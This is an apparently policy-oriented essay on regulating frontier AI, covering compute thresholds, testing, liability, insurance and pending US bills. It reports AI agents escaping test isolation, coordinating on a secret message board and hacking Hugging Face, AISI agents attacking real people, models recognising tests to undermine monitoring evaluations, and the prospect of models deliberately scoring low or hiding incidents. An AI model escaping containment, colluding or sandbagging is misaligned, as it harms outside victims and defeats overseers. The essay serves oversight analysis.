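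Larsen and colleagues add that a limit on training would not stop companies from discovering better methods. Companies could save up these discoveries and use them all at once when the limit rose, or thieves could steal them before then. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives people time to improve safety, and because the rules could improve once companies had agreed on any limit. They would prefer to restrict work on new methods as well.

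Kaplan would track four things: pre-training loss, a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together these cover more of what makes a model dangerous, but the last three are harder to measure than loss. Measuring general ability runs into the same difficulties METR has with long tasks, and models that recognise a test of how well they evade monitoring can undermine its results. Four measures would also be harder to agree on than one imperfect measure.

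Kaplan also writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. The state acts do not treat such models as frontier models. Compute can still serve as a first filter, but the states' threshold now misses some of the models it was meant to catch.

### Who should run the tests and set the line?

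Developers are in the best position to run capability tests because they have the model before anyone else and know how to get the best performance out of it. But a high score could delay a release, so they also have an incentive to get a low one. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service faced a similar choice over who should run Salmonella tests, and gave the job to its own inspectors instead of the meat plants.

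Outside testers need the developer's cooperation, and they may not be able to publish what they find. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusually deep access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Their agreement did allow METR to tell readers about the redactions and which conclusions depended on the hidden evidence. A law could solve part of the problem by requiring evaluators to give a regulator the complete report.

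Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out four levels of assurance for such work. At the first, which they regard as the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information and examine the whole company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to expire when its assumptions no longer hold, since a model can change within weeks of an audit. They propose a separate body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and they urge research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

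A government can test models itself, as Britain does through AISI. This avoids the problem of who pays, but the tests are still risky. AISI paused its most dangerous hacking evaluations after its agents attacked real people. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that it resumed most of its work at the end of September, after restricting the agents' internet access and adding real-time monitoring. An agency that must test every frontier model before release would need a way to keep such a pause from holding up the whole industry.

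Another possibility is to place outside evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this among the principles for legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put forward in November. Evaluators based at a company could see how a model behaves in ordinary work as well as in tests, which would help with models that recognise a test. They might also come to share the company's views, as inspectors sometimes do after years at one plant.

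Testers can estimate how much a model helps a novice, but that expertise does not qualify them to decide how much extra risk of an epidemic the public should accept in return for a better model. Each company now decides that for itself. Larsen and colleagues note that OpenAI's proposal does not specify who would judge whether a developer had stayed within the limit, and they want a third party to do it. A legislature could set the acceptable risk in general terms, and an agency could translate it into capability thresholds and keep some of the tests secret. Developers and outside testers could both run the tests.

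The agency would also need a rule for unclear results. Anthropic's approach to Opus 4 was to apply the safeguards unless it could rule out the danger. This suits a test where low scores are weak evidence of safety. It becomes less useful as models approach the top scores on the tests, because the agency would eventually be unable to rule out danger in any new model. Every frontier model would then need the full safeguards, and regulators would have to shift time from measuring what models can do to checking whether the safeguards work.

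## Liability for harm: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a very difficult cybersecurity exercise, and meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found each other on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days.

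Safety frameworks and capability tests are meant to prevent such events. Liability applies afterwards, by making whoever caused the harm pay for it. A court doesn't need to know how much computation went into a model or how it scored on a test, so liability avoids most of the problems with choosing a threshold.

### How the break-in came to light

Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking another company. OpenAI said it found out days later, when Hugging Face told it.

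OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. The company promised to isolate its test environments better, limit internet access more tightly and increase monitoring.

OpenAI also let in outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices examining events between 26 June and 13 July. Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, but the investigators concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI would score the test.

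Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes similar to OpenAI's, and METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### California's case

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two old, general state laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as the use of a river or a road.

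The state's central claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It says OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and often behaved deceptively, yet removed their safeguards for testing and ran them in an environment with exploitable flaws. It also says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. Meanwhile, OpenAI was assuring the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. The state further alleges that OpenAI had not set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

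A break-in at one company is not obviously a *public* nuisance, so the state also points to other incidents, including attacks on foreign government databases that held health information. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 of these cases. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

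OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). As of early December 2026, there was no public ruling in the case.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants each of the two defendants to pay a $2,500 penalty per violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Together, the defendants would owe $400,000 if it counted each of 80 incidents once, or $5 billion if it counted a misleading promise to each of a million Californian users.

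Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint decades earlier. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court reversed a nuisance judgment over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover selling a lawful product. OpenAI was not selling anything to Hugging Face, and its agents were running on its own computers, so it was much more directly connected to the harm than the companies in either case.

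California's suit is only partly about harm. A prosecutor can win penalties for misleading statements without showing that anyone lost money, and a court can order a company to end a nuisance before it does more damage. If California wins, the result may do more to clarify what a company must do after promising to monitor its agents than what it owes the people those agents hurt.

### When lawsuits work better than rules

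In economists' standard account, the choice between lawsuits and regulation should depend on four things: whether the company or the government knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run (Shavell 1984, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*).

Liability works better than regulation where the company knows more than the regulator, because it leaves the company to choose the precautions. OpenAI has the records of what its agents did, and the attorney general was still trying to get them in November. But a company may not read its own records, and Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Liability encourages a company to look for trouble only if ignorance is not a defense. And neither the companies nor anyone else knows the probability of a catastrophe.

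Ability to pay was no obstacle in July, when the damage was small by OpenAI's standards. It would be for a catastrophe. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance this year of causing $1 trillion in losses. The expected harm is 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The firm can lose at most everything it has, so its expected liability is 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. Shavell and other economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It also distorts the firm's choice of precautions:

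| What the firm does | Expected harm to everyone | Firm's expected liability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Halves the chance of the disaster | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Limits the damage to $200 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |

Halving the chance is worth $5 billion to society but only $500 million to the firm, so a firm that cared only about money would refuse to spend $600 million on it. Limiting the damage from $1 trillion to $200 billion would save society even more, but such a firm would spend nothing on it because either loss would bankrupt it. Containment plans, emergency shutdowns and early warnings to the public are all precautions that limit damage.

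The example assumes that somebody always sues and wins. Responsibility was unusually clear in July because the victim noticed the intrusion and OpenAI admitted that its agents had carried it out. A group of 15 states also demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. After an epidemic, by contrast, investigators might never learn that the person who started it had used a chatbot, and the developer would argue that the attacker was the real cause, much as Supreme Beef blamed its suppliers for the Salmonella. If the chance of a successful suit were one in two, the firm's expected liability would fall to $500 million, or 5 percent of the expected harm.

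Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to supervise safe companies as well as dangerous ones. The saving is small here because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Suppose supervision cost the government $100 million a year and the companies another $400 million. In the example, that would be worth paying if it reduced the expected harm by more than 5 percent. Lawsuits about a model's role in a disaster would also be expensive, since each side would need experts to reconstruct what the model had done.

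Liability is therefore a reasonable tool for an accident like the one in July. The case for making rules in advance is stronger for a catastrophe, because the firm's assets may not cover the harm and it is difficult to prove what happened. Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to be directly constrained.

Liability and regulation can also work together. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that the regulator cannot tell how risky each company is, and that companies sometimes avoid being sued or cannot pay for the harm they cause. Under these conditions, neither system alone reduces risk to the right level, and using both is generally better. A rule sets a minimum for every company, including those that no lawsuit would deter. Liability gives a company that knows it is riskier than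 average a reason to do more than the minimum, provided that obeying the rule doesn't protect it from being sued.

### Strict liability

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

The difference matters in an industry where every company's precautions are weak, because courts often consider what other companies do when deciding what is reasonable. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to the models, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). A company with the same gaps as its rivals could use that in its defence against a negligence claim, but not against a strict liability claim.

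Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like using explosives for blasting, for which American law already imposes strict liability. One objection is that courts usually reserve this category for uncommon activities, while more than a billion people use AI. Another is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model caused but receive only part of the benefit, so it might hold back products that do more good than harm. If a criminal misused a model, a court applying strict liability would still have to decide whether the developer or the criminal caused the harm.

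These complications don't arise in the July break-in, because no user or outside criminal was involved. Making companies strictly liable for what their own agents do during testing would be a narrower rule, and easier to defend, than making them liable for everything their customers do. A bill in Congress would go further and cover models' unintended actions against third parties generally. Florida already pleads strict liability, along with negligence and several other claims, in a suit over alleged harms from ChatGPT, as ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reported.

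Strict liability makes the company more likely to pay, but it doesn't increase the amount the company can pay. In the example, the expected liability stays at $1 billion.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could address the shortage of money by requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that covered the full $1 trillion would have to charge at least $10 billion a year. Halving the premium for a developer that halved the risk would give the developer the right incentive. Because its own money would be at stake, the insurer would also want to inspect the developer's test environments, which would add a private inspector.

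No insurer could offer such a policy, because the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together have less than $1 trillion in capital. A more realistic requirement of $50 billion would raise the total available for victims to $150 billion and the combined expected payout to $1.5 billion, only 15 percent of the expected harm.

Nuclear power has had this gap for decades. American operators must carry about $500 million of insurance for each site and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount, and Congress would decide what to do about any further losses.

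With no record of AI catastrophes, insurers would also have to guess what to charge. If they charged every developer the same, insurance could even make things worse, because developers would no longer risk losing their own money and would gain nothing by being careful.

### Damages for near misses

Weil's most unusual proposal is that when a company causes a small harm in a way that could have ended in a catastrophe, the court should award the victim ordinary compensation plus punitive damages for the risk the company imposed on everyone else.

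In the example, the firm's expected liability falls $9 billion a year short of the expected harm. Suppose it also has a 20 percent chance each year of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. To close the gap, the court would have to add

$9 billion / 0.2 = $45 billion

to the compensation for each near miss. The firm could pay this because it would still be solvent, as it would not be after a catastrophe. If near misses were rarer, the award would have to be larger. Below a rate of 9 percent a year it would exceed the firm's entire value, and the judgment-proof problem would return.

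Weil's proposal conflicts with the Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages. The Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a victim's losses came to $5 million, a court could normally add at most about $45 million, a thousandth of what the example requires. The Court has let juries consider harm that was likely but did not occur, but in 2007 it ruled that they may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case. Weil's damages are mostly for risks to such people. Courts also usually require proof of malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop. A legislature could replace the damages with a statutory fine, though the Constitution limits fines as well.

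A second problem is that the court would need to estimate the probability and size of the catastrophe. If experts' estimates of the probability ranged from 0.1 to 10 percent, the right award could be from $4.5 billion to $450 billion. The same uncertainty prevents regulators from enforcing a limit on expected deaths.

The proposal would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses. A developer that expected to pay $45 billion for admitting one would keep fewer records. In American aviation, by contrast, pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system generally avoid a penalty, and investigators learn things they would not otherwise hear. A law could reserve large damages for near misses that a company concealed, which would encourage disclosure but leave most of the $9 billion gap open.

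### Would any trigger have prevented the break-in?

California's frontier AI act already applied to OpenAI in July, so the problem was not that the law failed to cover the company. The table shows what different triggers would have meant before the attack.

| Trigger | Was it met before the attack? | What it could have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and revenue thresholds | Yes, for OpenAI as a company | Little, if OpenAI was not carrying out the monitoring it had promised |
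| Capability threshold | Only if results from earlier models counted, because the agents were still taking the test | Stronger isolation, if the law required it before testing |
| Realised harm | No | A remote prospect of paying for a small loss |
| An agent's escape from a test | Yes, according to the state | An early investigation, if OpenAI had noticed the escape |

A capability threshold can trigger safeguards too late in a case like this. Companies usually adopt stronger safeguards after a model scores highly, but a model that can break out of a test may do so before the test is scored. Regulators could address this by requiring developers to assume that a new model is at least as capable as the last one, and to isolate it accordingly until the results are in.

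An escape is the most useful of the four triggers, but only when combined with a duty to monitor, because a company can't report an escape it hasn't seen. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which once opposed the act, now wants it to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Pho noted that the state had said the break-in did not meet the act's reporting threshold, but it would have under this definition.

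### Small incidents as a measure of large ones

Losses of control are now common enough for regulators to count, with more than 80 at one company. An outcome standard could limit how many are allowed each year, using them as a proxy for much rarer disasters.

The raw count of escapes would be misleading. Suppose company A reports 40 escapes in 10 million test runs and company B reports 10 in 1 million. A has more escapes but a lower rate, 4 per million against 10. But if A's monitoring detects only a fifth of its escapes and B's detects all of them, A's true rate is 20 per million, twice B's. A limit on the reported rate would therefore penalize B for monitoring its agents properly.

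A regulator can estimate how many incidents a company misses by having someone else search the same records. Say the company's log lists 60 incidents, and outside investigators find 50, of which 30 are in the log. The company caught 60 percent of what the investigators found. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the total is about 60 / 0.6 = 100, so it missed about 40. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both searches miss the same well-hidden incidents, which is a concern with models that can conceal what they are doing.

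Even an accurate count of escapes would be little help in judging some dangers. An agent would have to get past the same barriers and monitors to escape permanently as to escape a test, so a fall in escapes is some evidence that permanent escape has become less likely. But it is no evidence about whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. No one knows how many escapes there are for each catastrophe, and a company could reduce its count by running easier tests.

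Incidents are more useful for finding out what went wrong. METR wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, including what drove the agents' behaviour and how training produced it. Ideally, independent researchers would do or at least review this work. A regulator could use the log as FSIS now uses its Salmonella results, as a reason to look more closely at a company rather than as a legal limit. Companies would then risk less by reporting incidents, and the regulator could reserve penalties for incidents they hid.

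## Bills before Congress: licensing, government testing and limits on inputs

A federal regulator could collect incident logs like these and send staff to examine a company's systems. As of early December 2026, three proposals in Congress, none of them law, would create such a regulator within the Department of Commerce. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a system for testing advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in force.

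Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the oldest bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. On 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the current versions.

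| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Safety frameworks and outside verification | Approval before release | Meet government safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes |
| Limits on growth or inputs | No | No | Yes, if the regulator sets them |

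### Who is covered

The July version of the FRONTIER Act used the same compute threshold as the states. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any substantial later modification (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A frontier developer was anyone who had trained such a model or started to. Two higher tiers depended on how much a developer and its affiliates had spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and very large ones would also have to hire licensed independent verifiers.

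This resembles the spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, but adds a compute threshold that a company must meet first. It could cover a start-up that has raised billions and sold nothing, which the states' revenue test misses. Rep. Obernolte's office argued that tying coverage to substantial research spending would spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. But a company that had only ever trained models using fewer than 10^26 operations would not be a frontier developer, however much it spent. Jared Kaplan says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below that threshold.

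The July bill would let the Commerce Department adjust the thresholds by rule, whereas California's technology department can only recommend changes. Under the state acts, a company can comply by publishing a vague safety framework. The bill would make that harder by having Commerce write minimum requirements for the frameworks.

### A licence or a power to block

The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The other two proposals would instead let officials block a release, which would go ahead unless they acted first.

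The difference matters most when officials are short of time. Suppose developers finish 30 models a year, and evaluators can assess only 20 of them by the planned release date. The other ten wait if release requires approval, but are released unassessed if it requires only that nobody has objected. A licence therefore gives developers a reason to want evaluators to have enough staff, but it delays harmless models along with dangerous ones.

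The SAFE AI Act falls in between. Models would have to meet government standards, and government evaluators would test them before deployment, including deployment inside the company. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype mainly responsible for the July break-in, so a release licence would not have applied to it. A test before internal deployment might not have stopped the break-in either, because the agents escaped during a test. But a government evaluator at the company might have noticed the earlier escapes that California says OpenAI ignored or missed.

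The MONITOR and FRONTIER acts rely on private organisations for testing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (September 2026) called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. Private testers can usually hire faster and pay more than a government agency. But if the developer chooses and pays them, they have the same reason to be lenient as any auditor hired by the company it audits, and much depends on whether the government is willing to take away a licence. Government evaluators avoid this conflict, but the agency has to recruit them, and the European unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began.

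If the government sets safety standards, it also has to decide what test result counts as safe enough, a decision the state acts leave to companies. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. It would still mostly impose management duties, with outsiders checking how well each developer carries them out.

### An input as the regulated quantity

The European AI Act and the state acts use training compute to help decide which frontier developers have duties, but they don't limit how much compute a developer may use. The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. This would be like letting OSHA, which requires a safety plan from any plant that holds more than 1,500 pounds of chlorine, also limit how much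 chlorine a plant may hold.

An error in a limit is more serious than an error in a trigger. If a harmless model crosses a trigger, its developer has to do some paperwork, whereas a limit could prevent the developer from training the model at all. But lawmakers can limit growth without predicting which model is dangerous, because the purpose is to give people time to find and fix problems before models become much more capable.

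How much time a limit on compute gives depends on how fast methods improve. Epoch AI and MIT researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer that used the same amount of compute every year would still gain as much as if it had multiplied its compute by 2.8 (2^(12/8)) each year with unchanged methods. The table shows the combined yearly growth for different limits, both at this rate and if methods improve twice as fast.

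| Yearly growth allowed in training compute | Combined growth, halving every 8 months | Combined growth, halving every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 2 times | 5.7 times | 16 times |
| 4 times (the recent trend) | 11.3 times | 32 times |

Freezing compute removes two doublings a year in either column, but improvements in methods still contribute one and a half or three. The faster rate may be closer to the present one, because OpenAI's pre-training loss has been falling much faster since early 2026. CAISI might also slow improvements in methods by limiting the compute companies use for experiments, but experiments are harder to separate from ordinary work than one large training run is.

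The form of a limit also affects competition. Suppose one company's largest run took 5 × 10^26 operations and its rival's took 10^26, and each may double its compute every year. If both do so, after three years they reach 4 × 10^27 and 8 × 10^26, and the rival still has a fifth of the leader's compute, even if it is the more careful of the two. A common ceiling would let the rival catch up, but would also let it increase its compute in one large jump. Any limit that applies only to developers in the American market would also give foreign developers a chance to catch up.

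CAISI could limit capability growth itself, which would cover gains from better methods as well as from extra compute. METR's time horizons have recently been growing about tenfold a year. A limit of fourfold a year would require each doubling to take at least six months. But nobody could check compliance until a model was trained. If the model exceeded the limit, the developer would already have paid for it and would have a strong reason to make it score badly. CAISI might therefore apply an input limit when companies plan training, and a capability limit when it decides what they may do with the trained model.

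The same clause would let CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. CAISI would have to decide what counts as meaningful. A researcher who approved 1,000 experiments proposed by AI in an eight-hour day would have less than 30 seconds for each. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, an earlier House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have CAISI track how far AI systems develop their successors. Tracking is less intrusive and would produce some of the evidence CAISI would need to choose a sensible limit.

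### Liability to outsiders

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face was clearly a third party, because it had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Under such a rule, a victim could seek compensation without relying on a state attorney general or old nuisance law.

The rule fits agents that act on their own better than it fits misuse. If a customer asks an agent to find a cheap hotel and it breaks into a booking site, neither the customer nor the developer intended the attack. If the customer asks it to break in, only the customer intended the attack, and the law would have to specify whose intention counts. A model that explains how to grow a virus has not itself acted against anybody, so the developer might owe nothing under this rule for an epidemic that followed.

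### The dispute over 10^25

On 16 October, Politico published another draft bill, written by Anthropic. The next day David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to its compute threshold. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft classifies models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems. That threshold is the same as the European one and a tenth of the one in the July FRONTIER Act. Sacks wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

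Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports Sacks's argument that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models. Large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. If compliance cost every developer $2 million a year, it would take 20 percent of a $10 million budget and 0.02 percent of a $10 billion one.

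Sacks is probably right that a fixed line at 10^25 will cover more companies every year, as forecasts for the European line also suggest. It is less likely to cover "most of Silicon Valley", because most start-ups build products on other companies' models and never train a large one. A law could still cover some of them if it counted the original training along with any later changes. A start-up that adapted Llama 3.1 405B, which is already above the line, could then become a frontier developer with hardly any computation of its own. The EU avoids this with its one-third rule.

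Kaplan's figures are the best argument for a threshold below 10^26. Some Claude models that used less computation than that advanced the frontier, so a threshold near 10^27 would miss them. A law could set a low compute threshold for simple duties, such as reporting a model and its test results, and reserve audits and licences for companies that also spend heavily on development. This would answer most of Sacks's complaint about cost, although a small company with a dangerous model would have only the simple duties.

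Many AI safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Registered evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have to report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The draft would also override some state laws.

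Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. The word "imminent" is a particular problem because a test can show that a model would help someone make a weapon, but it rarely shows that anybody is about to use it. However, a narrow power also makes it harder for officials to block a model for political reasons. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" but said it would revise it.

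These criticisms are compatible, because Sacks thought the trigger covered too many companies and the safety advocates thought the government could do too little about the companies it covered.

### Amodei's November outline

The outline in Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further than the October draft. He would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training as well as releases. He opposes a general pause but suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

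The wait is another way to limit growth, but it does not require anyone to choose a level of compute or capability. If each generation of models took 120 days to build and depended entirely on help from the one before, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to 210 days. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models could continue working during the wait. Officials would also have to decide when a model is "much stronger", which would again require capability tests.

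Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to its own advantage. Fixed compliance costs give some support to this charge. The waiting period is evidence against it, because the wait would mostly slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

### What would take effect first

If the SAFE AI Act passed, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. At the rate METR reported, a time horizon of 27 hours would double five times in 18 months, to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. But writing standards and hiring evaluators takes time. The EU waited a year after its AI Act came into force to apply the duties for general-purpose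 models, and another year to enforce them.

In the meantime, the Secretary could stop a model but would lack the testing system meant to identify which models to stop. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency power as being for serious and immediate danger. Officials would have to identify that danger from state incident reports, voluntary company disclosures and any testing the administration was already doing.

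The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins. Officials can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it harder to tell whether the auditor can see enough to contradict the company. No federal law yet requires a company to fix the problems an auditor finds.
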